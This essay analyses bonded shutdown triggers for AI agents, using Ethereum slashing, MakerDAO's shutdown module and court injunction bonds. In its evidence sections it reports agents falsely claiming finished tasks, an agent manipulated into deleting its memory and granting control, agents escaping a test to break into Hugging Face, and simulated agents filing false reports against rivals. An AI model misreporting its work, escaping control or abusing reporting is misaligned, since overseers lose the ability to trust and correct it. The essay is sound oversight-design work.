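Chorus One's *Ethereum’s Pectra Upgrade* puts the further penalty for a lone offender with 32 ETH at 0.00009 ETH. Before Pectra, the software rounded this penalty down to a whole number of ETH, so a validator that size paid nothing extra unless Ethereum slashed about 1 percent of all stake around the same time. For a small validator acting alone, the largest loss is now the charge for being offline. With 24 million ETH staked in total, mike and barnabé calculated this charge at about 0.07 ETH, roughly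 nine times the new initial penalty.

The reward for a report now equals the initial penalty. Someone who owned two validators could therefore use one to report the other and recover that penalty, though not the later penalties. Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum* explains that the reward is small because a larger one would encourage spam and false reports.

### The record so far

Slashing is rare. By June 2026 Rated had counted 573 slashed validators in 151 separate events, or roughly one validator in 2,000 over five and a half years. MigaLabs' *Slashed Validators Discrepancies in popular Block Explorers* (2024), which used Ethereum's own records, counted 438 by 17 September 2024. A year later, CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* cited the same group's data for a total of 525. Other press reports in September 2025 gave a slightly low total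 of fewer than 500 out of about 1.2 million validators.

MigaLabs made its count because the figures on two public websites differed from its own. One listed a validator that was still working normally, and the other listed two validators twice. Ethereum's proofs were sound, but people had copied the results incorrectly. A witness who relied on the first website would have accused an innocent party, so anyone who accepts a trigger should check the original evidence.

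On 10 September 2025, Ethereum slashed 39 validators belonging to Ankr, a company that runs validators for customers. Ankr had connected them to SSV Network, which spreads control of each validator over several machines. According to SSV Network's *Post-Mortem* (2025), SSV's staff detected the slashings at 13:17 and contacted Ankr at 13:38, and Ankr had shut down the affected machines by 13:45. Ankr later confirmed that it had started a duplicate set-up by mistake during maintenance, so the same validators were signing votes in two places.

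The proof was correct, and nobody had meant any harm. The losses were probably small. CryptoSlate reported that one validator lost 0.3 ETH, then worth about $1,300, and estimated that 40 validators, including one from a separate case that day, might have lost more than $52,000 in total. But under the Pectra rules, a validator would need a stake of about 1,200 ETH to lose 0.3 ETH at once. If each of the 40 held 32 ETH, they would have lost about 0.3 ETH together, so the estimate may be forty times too high.

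Almost all recorded slashings were accidents like Ankr's. In February 2024, Consensys' *Understanding Slashing in Ethereum Staking* attributed all 414 slashings up to then to operational errors, as far as the company knew. eth2book.info likewise traces all but one case to people running the same validator in two places.

### A correct proof and a tiny penalty

The exception happened in April 2023. Most Ethereum validators use a program called MEV-Boost, which lets them hire specialists to choose and order the transactions in a block. A go-between called a relay shows the validator only a summary of the block and reveals the contents after the validator has signed the summary. The relay withholds the contents until then because they include trading strategies that a dishonest validator could exploit.

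In the April case, a validator signed a summary in which two important fields contained only zeros. The relay failed to check them and revealed the block. The validator then used the contents to build a different block, which took money from sandwich bots, automated traders that profit by placing trades just before and after someone else's. The *Post mortem* by Flashbots, the organization behind MEV-Boost, calls this theft and puts the loss at about $20 million. Prosecutors later put it at about $25 million.

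The validator had also committed a slashable offense by signing two versions of the same block. The initial penalty at the time was 1 ETH, or about $1,800, less than one ten-thousandth of the money the validator took. Even its whole stake of 32 ETH was only about 0.3 percent of that money. Slashing could not have prevented the loss either, since there is no contradiction to punish until the validator signs the second version. The relay's team switched the relay off about eight hours later.

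The US government charged two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, with wire fraud. Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025) reported that the jury could not agree after a three-week trial and three days of deliberation. On 16 November 2026 the judge, Jessica Clarke, acquitted them. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) says she found that the false fields could not support a fraud conviction because they "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient". The relay had never checked them. She also noted that Ethereum had no terms of use.

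The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* reported that Clarke stressed she was not deciding whether the brothers' conduct was "right or moral". So "theft" is Flashbots' description, not a court's finding. A program can establish in a fraction of a second that a validator signed two blocks, but the courts took two and a half years from the indictment to decide whether the scheme was fraud, and people may well keep arguing about whether it was wrong.

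### Acts, faults and dangers

In both cases the software proved that a validator had contradicted itself. It was not designed to distinguish a careless company from someone taking $20 million, and it could not. This works for Ethereum because a contradiction threatens the chain whatever the motive, and because a lone mistake now costs little. An AI agent loses much more if it misses a day's business because of a proof that turns out to mean nothing.

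Suppose a program proves that the example agent signed two conflicting promises, so the chance that it signed them is close to 100 percent. The threshold formula should instead use the probability that an agent that signs conflicting promises also places unauthorized orders, because those orders cause the $1 million loss.

If one of Ethereum's 151 slashing events was an attack, about 0.7 percent of proven contradictions there have come from attacks. At the same rate, a proof against the example agent would justify a one-hour pause, whose threshold is 0.2 percent, but not a 24-hour stop, whose threshold is 4.6 percent. The comparison is rough because slashing may have deterred most deliberate offenders, leaving mainly accidents in the record, and because nobody knows how often AI agents contradict themselves innocently.

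An innocent fault can still be dangerous. If the operator accidentally runs two copies of the purchasing agent, both may order the same goods, and the suppliers will lose as much as if it had been deliberate. The extra copy should be shut down at once and blame considered later, because the decision to stop an agent should depend on the danger, and the operator's fault matters mainly to any penalty. Ethereum's software stops and penalizes a validator in one step. Some other blockchains, such as Polkadot, allow people to cancel a slash before it takes effect.

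Ethereum's further penalty depends on how many validators misbehave together, so it requires no judgment about motive. This would suit AI agents in one respect, because a hundred copies of an agent flooding a website are more dangerous than one. But copies of the same agent share the same bugs. If a software fault made a third of Ethereum's validators contradict themselves, their owners would lose their entire stake without having done anything dishonest. The number of agents misbehaving together is a good reason to stop them quickly, but it is poor evidence that their owners acted dishonestly.

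Even a simple measurement can fail to distinguish honest from malicious behavior. After the April attack, Flashbots and the relay teams found that a validator could also cheat by requesting a block too late. The relays began refusing requests made more than two seconds into a validator's turn, but some honest validators then missed their turns, so the relays extended the limit to three seconds. Flashbots concluded that honest and malicious late requests were "indistinguishable", since an honest validator might be far away. A limit on how often an agent may visit a website would have the same problem, because an agent might exceed it by retrying after a fault.

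### What signatures, identifiers and chips can prove

Evidence against an AI agent will rarely be as clear as two signed votes, but operators can improve it by having their agents sign records of what they do. A digital signature is made with a secret key and checked with a matching public key. A valid signature on an order shows that someone with the secret key approved exactly that text, but not who had the key or whether the text is true.

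In a signed log, each entry is signed and contains a fingerprint of the entry before it, so nobody can alter an old entry without breaking every later link. But an operator with the key can rewrite the whole log and sign it again. To make this detectable, the operator could send the newest signed fingerprint to an outside body every hour. Rewriting the log would then produce two conflicting signed fingerprints for the same hour, which a program could check as Ethereum checks votes.

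No technique of this kind can prove that the log is complete, because the operator may never have recorded an action. The best check is usually a record that someone else holds. If a supplier has a signed order that is missing from the operator's log, that is evidence that the log is incomplete.

An accurate log can also be incomplete. About an hour and a half before the Ankr incident, Ethereum slashed a single validator connected to SSV. SSV's logs contained only one signature for the relevant period, but the blockchain held two. SSV concluded that the other had come from outside its system. Its logs may have been accurate about its own machines, but they could not show how someone used the same key elsewhere.

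An AI agent's own account is even less reliable. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a two-week experiment in February 2026 in which twenty researchers tried to make AI agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, long-term memory and control of their own machines. They could edit any file in their workspace, including their instructions and the records of their actions. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when it had not. For example, one said it had deleted confidential information that was still accessible.

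An agent identifier is a name or number, ideally with its own key, that a register links to an operator. A witness can use it to find out whom to accuse and where to send the trigger. It helps only if the agent presents it, so websites and suppliers would have to refuse agents without one. Standards for this are at an early stage. Shapira and colleagues note that NIST, the US standards agency, announced an initiative in February 2026 that prioritizes agent identity and authorization.

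A label that anyone can type is poor evidence of who runs a validator. Validators can add a short text to the blocks they propose, and during the September 2025 slashings EthStaker, a community of validator owners, saw the names Allnodes, SSV and StakeFi in these texts. CryptoSlate reported that early accounts pointed to those three names, although most of the validators turned out to be connected to Ankr. People made this mistake even though they knew which keys had signed the votes.

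Hardware attestation helps establish which program was running. A chip in the server measures the software as it loads, then signs the measurement with a key the manufacturer built in. An outsider can compare the signed measurement with the software the operator promised to run. This check depends on trusting the manufacturer, and researchers have extracted keys from some of these chips. Even a perfect attestation cannot show whether the software is safe, what instructions an agent received, or whether another copy is running elsewhere, as happened at Ankr.

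Rerunning the model could provide further evidence. Language models often give slightly different answers to the same request, so a different answer on a second run proves little. EigenCloud, Eigen Labs' cloud platform, has reported exactly repeatable outputs across 10,000 runs, with less than about 2 percent extra computation. With such a system, a checker who had the model and the original request could confirm whether that model wrote a particular sales message. But the operator would have to reveal the true request, and the rerun still wouldn't show whether the message was deceptive.

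| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed message | Someone with the key approved this text | Who had the key; whether the text is true |
| Signed log with outside fingerprints | Nobody has rewritten the recorded entries | Actions that the operator never recorded |
| Agent identifier | Which operator registered the agent | Whether someone else was using it |
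| Hardware attestation | Which software loaded on a given machine | Whether it is safe; whether other copies exist |
| Repeatable output | Whether a model gives this answer to a given request | Whether the request is genuine; whether the answer is harmful |

### Linking an act to an agent

A witness usually sees an effect and has to work back to the agent that caused it. A supplier that suspects the example agent of using someone else's account has to show that the order came from a certain key, that the key belonged to the agent, and that the agent belongs to the operator named in the trigger. If the supplier is 90 percent sure of each claim, and the possible errors are independent, it can be only about 73 percent sure that it has the right operator. This estimate doesn't include the separate question of whether the account's owner gave permission.

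In the Hugging Face break-in, the last link, from the agents to their operator, was missing. A register of agents might not have helped, because agents that had escaped from a test would have had no reason to identify themselves. Cloud providers can often name the customer renting a server, so a shutdown scheme would need their help in cases like this.

Someone who steals an AI agent's key, such as a competitor, could use it to produce valid evidence against the agent. On Ethereum, a thief with a validator's key can sign two conflicting votes and have the validator slashed, because the key did sign both. A stolen key would still justify some response, since whoever has it could place orders in the agent's name. But canceling the key and issuing a new one would be enough, without shutting the agent down for a day.

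A witness can also provoke the violation. In one test in *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher who did not own the agents overloaded their owner's email server through ordinary-looking correspondence with them. In the 2023 Ethereum case, the brothers placed eight bait transactions to attract the bots. A competitor could lure an agent into repeatedly visiting a website, then report it for flooding. The log would be accurate, but the competitor would still have triggered the shutdown in bad faith. Evidence should therefore include what happened just before the violation, and the witness should have to disclose any dealings with the agent.

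### Agents that report one another

Olas is a project that builds AI agents on blockchains. Its *Threat model* describes a design in which several parties each run at least one copy of the same agent and lock up a deposit for every copy. The copies communicate with one another, and if one departs from the agreed program, another copy can submit a fraud proof to the blockchain, which takes the offender's deposit. The design typically guarantees that the agent will run as long as no more than a third of the copies are malicious.

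This design deals with two of the witness's problems. All the copies run the same program, so a witness running one copy can work out what the others should be doing, and the register of deposits shows who runs each one. The design works best when the program always gives the same result for the same input. If two honestly run copies used a language model that sometimes varied its answers, a disagreement between them would not prove fraud.

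The design doesn't protect outsiders, though. If the program tells the agent to flood a website, every copy will obey and none will have anything to report. Only the owner can shut down the whole agent, and Olas assumes the owner is honest. The owner also locks up a deposit, but it is meant to ensure that the owner eventually returns everyone else's deposits. The website's customers can't assume the owner is honest. They would need a right to submit evidence themselves, and a rule about how agents must treat outsiders in addition to the rule about following the program.

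### The identity of the witness

Ethereum can ignore who reports an offense because the two signatures prove it. An AI agent that accepts shutdown requests from strangers has a harder problem. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent believed a researcher who posed as its owner, and it complied with requests to shut down, delete its stored memory and give the researcher administrative control. It had recognized and refused an earlier attempt at the same deception.

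In another test, a researcher confronted an agent that had published people's names without their consent. The complaint was fair, and the agent offered to remove the name. The researcher rejected the offer and kept demanding more, until the agent had deleted entries from its memory, agreed to leave the chat server and stopped answering people uninvolved in the dispute. A single message from the agent's owner reversed the decision to leave.

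Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, not measuring how common they are, and they did not follow the software's own security advice in their set-up. Still, two failures are enough to show that it is dangerous to let an agent judge demands for its own shutdown. A persistent stranger could stop the agent without posting a bond, providing evidence or having anyone ratify the demand. Shutdown requests should instead go to a separate system that the agent cannot edit and that verifies them by more than the sender's name. That system could then instruct the operator or the cloud provider to shut the agent down.

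A witness needs no authority over the agent to file a trigger and should gain none of the owner's authority by filing one. A successful trigger might pause the agent or take away its power to spend, but it should never let the witness read the agent's memory, delete its records or change its instructions. Deleting the records would also destroy evidence that the operator needs to contest the stop.

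How much anyone needs to know about the witness depends on the violation. A witness who presents two conflicting signatures can be anonymous. When a website is flooded, reports from ten independent customers are much better evidence than reports from one customer with ten accounts, so someone has to check that the accounts belong to different people. When a sales message is deceptive, a ratifier would want to know whether the witness competes with the seller, because a competitor may be right but its choice of which messages to show deserves less trust.

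Requiring witnesses to give their names can silence honest ones, particularly the operator's employees and small suppliers that depend on its orders. A scheme could reveal the witness's identity to the ratifier but conceal it from the operator, at least until the ratifier decides. The operator would then find it harder to argue that the witness had a grudge or had provoked the agent, so the ratifier would have to investigate both possibilities. An anonymous witness can still deposit a bond, and the scheme has to rely more on that bond when the proof is weaker or less is known about the witness.

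## How large the bond and the reward should be

A supplier that suspects the example agent of using someone else's account has to decide whether to bet money on its suspicion. It loses its bond, B, if the ratifiers reject the trigger, and gets it back with a reward, R, if they confirm it. If q is the chance of confirmation, the trigger earns q × R on average and loses (1 − q) × B, so it pays when

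q > B / (B + R)

This has the same form as the F / (F + M) threshold for stopping an agent. If the ratifiers are always right, q is the chance that the violation is real. Setting B/R equal to F/M then gives witnesses a reason to file exactly when a stop does more good than harm. For the example agent, F/M is 48,000 / 1,000,000, or 0.048. A bond of $4,800 with a reward of $100,000 has that ratio, as does a bond of $48 with a reward of $1,000. With either pair, filing is profitable if the supplier thinks the chance of a real violation is above 4.6 percent. These sums, like all those for the example agent, are illustrative, and no published scheme uses them.

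*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) derives nearly the same rule for a different kind of dispute. In its design, an operator deposits money to pay for accidents, such as an agent deleting too much of a customer's database. A claim on that money succeeds unless somebody posts a bond and disputes it. The paper's rule also includes the cost of checking the claim, c, which raises the threshold to (B + c) / (B + R).

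If the two sides post equal bonds and checking is cheap, the threshold is 50 percent. That may suit a dispute about money, during which the agent keeps running. It would be far too high for the example agent, because most of the damage would happen before a witness thought a violation was as likely as not.

Because checking costs money, the size of the reward also matters to an honest witness, not just its ratio to the bond. With a $4,800 bond and a $100,000 reward, having to spend $5,000 on an investigation raises the supplier's threshold from 4.6 to 9.4 percent. A $1,000 reward would never be worth pursuing. In a simulation by Bindschaedler and colleagues, losses were about five times higher when no outsider found it worthwhile to dispute inflated claims.

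### Deterring a competitor

A competitor that wants the agent idle on the morning of a sale doesn't need to win the case. It gains an amount G from the stop itself, whatever the ratifiers decide later. They may also make a mistake in its favor. If e is the wrongful-confirmation rate, the competitor collects the reward with probability e and loses the bond with probability 1 − e. A false trigger loses money on average only if

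B > (G + e × R) / (1 − e)

Suppose G is $10,000 and the ratifiers confirm 2 percent of false triggers. If the scheme keeps B/R at 0.048, the bond has to be about $17,750 and the reward about $370,000. Both rise quickly as the ratifiers become less reliable:

| False triggers confirmed | Bond needed | Matching reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10,000 | $208,000 |
| 1% | $12,800 | $267,000 |
| 2% | $17,750 | $370,000 |
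| 3% | $29,000 | $604,000 |
| 4% | $78,900 | $1,645,000 |
| 4.6% or more | No bond is enough | – |

At 4 percent, the reward already exceeds the harm from the violation. At 4.6 percent, a trigger the witness knows is false has the same chance of success as the weakest honest trigger the scheme is meant to encourage. Filing the false trigger costs nothing on average, even without the $10,000. Raising the bond doesn't help, because the reward rises with it.

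One solution is to raise the bond alone. Ratifiers sometimes uphold a false trigger by mistake and pay the reward, so a false trigger costs an honest witness less on average than the full bond. This average cost should be 0.048 of the reward. The reward can then stay at G × M/F, or $208,000, however often the ratifiers make this mistake. The bond would be about $14,500 at an error rate of 2 percent and $34,300 at 10 percent, and honest witnesses would still act on a 4.6 percent chance that the trigger is true. If the ratifiers also reject some true triggers, the reward has to rise. Nobody will know G or e precisely when a scheme starts, so a bond of $17,750 and a reward of $370,000 are still a fair guide to the scale.

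### The griefing factor

G is the hardest of these numbers to find, since an attacker will not disclose it. The griefing factor does not require G, because it compares only the victim's loss with the attacker's. Buterin (2018), in *Discouragement Attacks*, counts the factor as infinite if the attacker can do harm for free or at a profit. *An analysis of griefs and griefing factors*, from the blockchain arbitration company Kleros, recommends keeping the factor as small as possible, so that only someone with a large outside motive would attack.

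With a $17,750 bond and a $370,000 reward, a false trigger costs the attacker $10,000 on average, because ratifiers occasionally uphold one by mistake. The operator loses $48,000, so the factor is 4.8. To bring it down to 1 with perfect ratifiers, the bond would have to be $48,000, which is the operator's loss from a false stop, and the reward $1 million, which is the loss to outsiders from a missed violation. This is the neatest solution in theory, but few witnesses could afford the bond.

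When the evidence fits both sides' accounts equally well, a bond cannot make the griefing factor low for both. Suppose a supplier complains that the agent never answered a message, and the operator replies that the supplier never sent it. If nobody can tell who is lying, each side can exploit any rule that penalizes the other for silence. The Kleros paper points out that the two sides' griefing factors are then reciprocals, so at least one of them must be 1 or more.

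Buterin's main concern was an attacker who accepts losses for a while to drive others out. On a blockchain that divides a fixed reward among its validators, those who remain earn more once their rivals have left. A company competing with the operator of a purchasing agent could use the same tactic. Ten false triggers would cost the competitor about $100,000 and the operator $480,000, and the competitor might find that worthwhile if the operator's customers left for good. So a bond that deters a single false trigger can be too small to deter a series of them.

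### Who pays the reward, and who gets it

A reward of $370,000, which is 37 percent of the harm that a timely stop prevents, would probably have to come from a stake that the operator deposits before running the agent. For comparison, *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) reports that two US financial regulators pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties they help to collect. It recommends a higher share for AI because insiders may give up lucrative careers, and it found that 57 to 67 percent of the whistleblowers it studied suffered retaliation. That argument is weaker for outside witnesses such as suppliers and customers, who usually risk less than employees.

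Victims also need smaller rewards. A supplier that would lose $100,000 from the violation already gains that much if the agent is stopped in time, so a scheme that aims for a total incentive of $208,000 has to pay it only $108,000. Smaller rewards also give people less reason to manufacture violations. However, the supplier would be tempted to understate its losses to collect more, and a witness who isn't a victim would still need the full $208,000.

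If several witnesses notice the same violation and only the first is paid, the others get nothing for their investigations. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a design for detecting contradictory records in supply chains, warns that observers will therefore check too little. *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (Lee, Nguyen and Lee, 2025) shows that if N challengers each have an equal chance of being first, the reward has to cover all N investigations plus the cost of one completed challenge. Twenty witnesses who each spend $5,000 would need a reward of more than $100,000 to break even on average.

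The result is worse if places in the queue are for sale. Bidding for first place uses up the winner's profit, and if the accused controls the queue, it can sell the place to an accomplice. Lee and colleagues prove that honest challengers can lose money in both cases, however large the reward. They propose dividing the reward among everyone who files a valid challenge in time. The reward still has to cover everybody's costs, but challengers no longer gain anything by buying a place. A shutdown scheme could copy this by letting later witnesses join a trigger with their own evidence. It would need to check that these witnesses had done some investigating, or people would join every strong case for a share of the reward.

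An operator's stake has to be large enough to cover several payouts at once. Bindschaedler and colleagues simulated an operator whose stake was ten times the largest single payout. The stake fully covered eight simultaneous failures but not sixteen. Copies of an AI agent share the same faults, so an operator with fifty copies could easily owe more in rewards than its stake covers.

How a scheme divides the operator's stake can also affect the verdict. *EigenAI* (2026), a system for checking the outputs of AI models, gives part of a slashed stake to the challenger and part to the verifiers who decide the case. *TAO* (2025), which has a similar purpose, pays its committee a fixed fee whatever the outcome. The fixed fee is safer for a shutdown scheme because ratifiers who earn more by confirming will tend to confirm more false triggers. An increase of even a few percentage points in the rate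 of false confirmations would invalidate the calculations in the table.

### MakerDAO's Emergency Shutdown Module

The closest working precedent for a paid-for stop was the Emergency Shutdown Module of MakerDAO, a lending system on Ethereum. MakerDAO's users deposited cryptocurrency as collateral and borrowed Dai, a currency meant to be worth a dollar. Holders of a token called MKR voted on the rules, so someone with enough MKR could vote to take the collateral. The module let a minority of holders shut down the whole system before that happened.

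To trigger MakerDAO's emergency shutdown, holders of its MKR token had to deposit a set amount between them. They lost these tokens forever, whether or not the shutdown went ahead, according to *ESM*, the shutdown module's technical documentation. The remaining holders could vote to replace the tokens afterward but didn't have to. The depositors received no reward and lost their tokens even if they were right, whereas a witness against an AI agent would lose the bond only if the trigger failed.

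The module was also not fully open to outsiders. Only MKR owners could use it. Anyone else, including people with savings in Dai and delegates who voted on owners' behalf, would have had to buy MKR first.

MakerDAO's ESM threshold started at 50,000 MKR. MakerDAO polled holders on an increase in October 2021 (MakerDAO, 2021) and again in January 2022. In May 2022, *Raise the ESM Minimum Threshold, MKR Vesting* (MakerDAO, 2022) proposed raising the threshold from 100,000 to 150,000 MKR, and it eventually reached 500,000.

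One reason for the increases was that someone could make money by shutting the system down. An attacker could borrow MKR and sell it, trigger the shutdown, then buy the tokens back after the price collapsed and return them. *Setting the Emergency Shutdown Module (ESM) Threshold*, which used market data from June 2022, assumed that an attacker could borrow 110,000 MKR and that the price would fall from $1,500 to $75. The attacker would make $156.75 million on the borrowed tokens, but destroying 150,000 MKR to trigger the shutdown would cost $225 million, for a net loss of about $68 million.

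At the same prices, an attacker could have met the original threshold by destroying 50,000 MKR at a cost of $75 million, leaving a profit of nearly $82 million. Even with a threshold of 100,000 MKR, the profit would have been almost $7 million. The attacker would have broken even at about 104,500 MKR, which is 95 percent of the tokens available to borrow, because the price was expected to fall by 95 percent. The analysis recommended a threshold well above the amount that anyone could borrow.

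It also describes 150,000 MKR as over 15 percent of the supply, so there must have been fewer than a million tokens, and 500,000 was more than half of them. A mechanism for protecting a minority had come to require a majority of all tokens. This made not only attacks but also legitimate shutdowns extremely expensive.

Almost nobody used the module. MakerDAO's public *Emergency Shutdown Module* page lists three deposits between February 2022 and October 2023, totaling 0.001306 MKR, or about two dollars at the 2022 price. This does not prove that the cost deterred honest holders, because MakerDAO may never have had an emergency that called for a shutdown. But the 2022 analysis gives a good reason to think the cost would have deterred them. A holder who discovered a serious fault could sell the tokens at once instead of destroying them for everyone else's benefit. The analysis suggested that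 MakerDAO might as well switch the module off.

The documentation also warned holders who couldn't reach the threshold alone that a small deposit was "poor strategy", because the voters in control would notice it and could disable the module before others joined in. It advised gathering support in private first. For the same reason, operators of AI agents shouldn't be able to switch off the shutdown procedure or watch a group of witnesses pool a bond.

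*A new defence against governance attacks* proposed a milder alternative. Holders who deposited enough MKR, 50,000 in its example, would block pending decisions for a week instead of shutting everything down. They would get their tokens back after a month, or sooner if the other holders agreed they had acted in good faith. According to the proposal, holders had only 48 hours to act under the existing rules, and large holders often kept their tokens with custodians who could not move them that fast. At $1,500 a token and 5 percent interest, locking up 50,000 MKR for a month would have cost about $310,000, compared with $75 million for destroying the tokens. The bond for briefly pausing an AI agent could be similarly mild, putting the witness's money at risk only if the witness asked for a longer stop.

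In May 2025, MakerDAO, now called Sky, voted on a proposal that disabled the module "by setting the amount of MKR required to trigger it to infinity" (Sky, 2025). Sky's developer page *Emergency Shutdown* now marks the module as deprecated. ChainSecurity's *Sky ChiefMigration Audit* checked the software for the change but not the economic consequences of removing the module.

Someone could make the same kind of bet against the operator of an AI agent if the operator's shares trade on a stock exchange. A person who bet $5 million against the shares and caused a 1 percent fall would gain $50,000, five times the $10,000 assumed for the competitor, so the bond would also have to be five times larger, or about $89,000. MakerDAO could count the tokens available to borrow, but the operator of an AI agent may not know how much money people have bet against it. A ban on betting against a company while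 filing a trigger against its agent would probably help more than a larger bond.

### How courts set injunction bonds

US courts have long required security from people who ask them to stop something before the verdict. Under Rule 65(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may grant a preliminary injunction only if the applicant, unless it is the federal government, gives security for the losses of anyone "found to have been wrongfully enjoined or restrained". The judge sets the amount, usually by estimating how much the other side would lose if the injunction turned out to be wrong.

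The bonds that courts require vary enormously in size. *The Risk of a Preliminary Answer* (Crouch, 2026) describes a 2006 case in which a court stopped the sale of a generic version of the heart drug Plavix. The generic manufacturer asked for a $4 billion bond, and the court set it at $400 million. Law360's *DOJ Seeking Steep Costs To Make Challengers Think Twice* mentions two groups of retirees who sued in the 1990s to stop cuts to their benefits. One group's bond was $250, and the other's was $7 million, the amount its former employer would have to pay out in a year.

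Posner (2010), in *Habitat Education Center v. United States Forest Service*, explains why judges should err on the high side when setting a bond. An environmental group had blocked a $55,000 logging contract for a season and objected to its $10,000 bond. Posner replied that the bond only caps what the group might have to pay. The enjoined party recovers only the losses it proves, so an excessive bond does limited damage. If the bond is too small, a wrongly enjoined party can never recover losses above that amount. The Forest Service had so far asked for only $2,350, the cost of holding another auction.

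According to Posner, judges sometimes waive the bond when the injunction poses no risk of loss to the other side, or when the applicant desperately needs the injunction but cannot afford full security. In the second case, the judge weighs the harm of a smaller bond against the harm of leaving the applicant without protection. Posner refused to add an exemption for charities, because the people they wrongly stop are as innocent as anyone else's victims.

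Courts disagree about how freely to use these exceptions. In July 2026 a federal appeals court upheld an injunction against another generic drug but overturned the trial judge's decision to waive the bond. The judge had worried about "a chilling effect on access to justice". Crouch explains that the appeals court had to follow precedents from the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware and New Jersey and treats the bond as almost compulsory in commercial cases. Some other circuits let the judge set the bond at zero.

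Defendants can also demand bonds to deter lawsuits. In March 2025, the White House's *Ensuring the Enforcement of Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65(c)* directed government lawyers to request them from people seeking injunctions against federal policies. By the time ABA Journal's *Citing 'anti-democratic takeover' by 'activist' plaintiffs, Trump seeks money bond* reported on the directive, several judges had already denied such requests. Brown Goldstein & Levy's *To Bond, or Not to Bond?* explains that one of them had set the bond at zero in February because the amount the government seemed to want would have kept the plaintiffs out of court. Operators of AI agents would have the same incentive to exaggerate their losses, so setting bonds by a formula published in advance would be better than arguing over the amount for each trigger.

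A company that wins its case after being placed under an injunction can recover only the damages it can prove, up to the amount of the bond. Crouch cites a 1983 Supreme Court ruling that there is no claim for damages without a bond. The main exception is for malicious lawsuits, which the victim has to prove separately (Department of Justice's *Civil Resource Manual 214 Injunctions*). An applicant who drops the case can still be liable on the bond, but only if the court finds that the injunction was wrongful (Second Circuit's *U.S. D.I.D. Corp. v. Windstream Communications, Inc* (2014)).

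If a court applied this approach to the example agent, it would set the bond at about $48,000 and offer no reward, because someone who wins an injunction gets only the injunction. A supplier that expected to lose $100,000 would then act only if the chance of a violation was above 32 percent. The threshold would fall to 4.6 percent only for a group of victims who together stood to lose the whole $1 million. Requiring a bond that covers all of the operator's losses is fair, but it makes each victim weigh those losses against only a fraction of the harm to outsiders.

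An applicant for an injunction also has to persuade a judge before anything stops, which screens out many weak or malicious requests. A trigger takes effect without a judge, so its bond has to screen out more of them, and witnesses will find it harder to get an exception.

### Witnesses without money

An obvious objection to bonds is that they silence people who cannot afford them. The formula for the witness's choice does not account for this because it treats a dollar as equally important to everyone. Suppose a small supplier has savings of $20,000 and sees a 10 percent chance that the example agent is committing a violation. Posting a $17,750 bond for a $370,000 reward would earn the supplier about $21,000 on average, but it would also carry a 90 percent chance of losing nearly all its savings.

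Economists often model this kind of caution by assuming that losing half of one's money hurts as much as doubling it helps. On that assumption, the small supplier would file only if the chance of confirmation were at least 42 percent. A company with $1 million would file at 5.4 percent, close to the 4.6 percent the scheme intends. The objection is therefore correct, and a bigger reward would barely help, because the supplier is deterred by what it would lose if its filing were not confirmed.

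**Pooled bonds** work in theory but are hard to arrange in time. If ten such suppliers each put in $1,775 and divided the reward, each would be willing to file at about 8 percent, but they would have to find one another and agree while the violation was costing outsiders $50,000 an hour. MakerDAO's holders faced the same difficulty with a 48-hour deadline. A trade association could collect the money in advance and appoint someone to decide when to use it.

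A sponsor could put up the bond in exchange for part of the reward. For the witness whose triggers are right 8.3 percent of the time, each trigger would earn a sponsor about $30,700 and lose about $16,300 on average, leaving about $14,400 to share. The sponsor would also have a reason to check the evidence first. But sponsors would favor violations that carry large rewards, and a competitor could use one to conceal its involvement, so the ratifier should know who supplied the money.

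Sureties are companies that guarantee court bonds for a fee. Posner mentions that the environmental group might have bought its $10,000 bond for $300. At that rate, a $17,750 bond would cost about $530. But a surety expects the applicant to repay whatever it pays out, as Crouch explains, and often asks for collateral on large bonds, so using a surety helps a witness whose money is tied up but not one who has no money.

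Reducing or waiving the bond for poor witnesses is riskier here than in court. A scheme could keep the same threshold for a poor witness by cutting the bond and the reward together, for example to $1,775 and $37,000. An attacker posing as a poor witness would then lose only about $1,000 on average for a stop worth $10,000. A full waiver makes most sense when a program can check the proof, as with two conflicting signatures. For weaker evidence, a witness without a bond could request a one-hour pause while someone decides whether a longer stop is justified.

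This pause should carry little or no reward. Its F/M ratio is only 0.002, so if the scheme paid a matching reward, no bond would deter false triggers once the ratifiers confirmed 0.2 percent of them. Victims would still have a good reason to ask for the pause without a large reward.

A witness who can afford one bond may need to post several. *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025), a design for settling disputes on the Bitcoin network, lets an honest party defend a claim with a fixed amount of capital, however many challengers appear. It can guarantee challengers the same only by limiting how many disputes run at once. If an operator ran a hundred copies of an agent, a witness who had to post a bond against each one could run out of money. One trigger and one bond should therefore cover every copy with the same fault.

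### Reputation and rising bonds

A good record could replace some of the money. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested this in simulations where AI agents marketed products, competed as chatbots or shared a fishery. Half of the agents behaved badly, and any agent could report another for breaking the rules. At first, the accused agent was removed immediately after every report. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, some of the bad agents filed false reports to remove competitors, and good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. Ye and Steinhardt had trained these bad agents only on harmful advice and insecure code, not on reporting.

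They then added a small language model to check the reports, and tried removing any agent whose report it rejected. This worked very well against agents instructed to abuse the system. But it also removed good agents for honest mistakes, and in one setting it did worse than removing agents at random.

The most dependable method, which came first or second in 11 of 12 settings, gave each reporter a reliability score and penalized each false report more heavily than the last. With one choice of penalty, a new reporter's score falls from 0.67 to 0.33 after one rejected report and to 0.17 after two. Nobody loses the right to report, but a reporter with a low score needs others to make the same accusation before anyone checks it. A shutdown scheme could apply the same idea by doubling the bond after each rejected trigger, from $17,750 to $35,500 and then $71,000, or by requiring a second witness.

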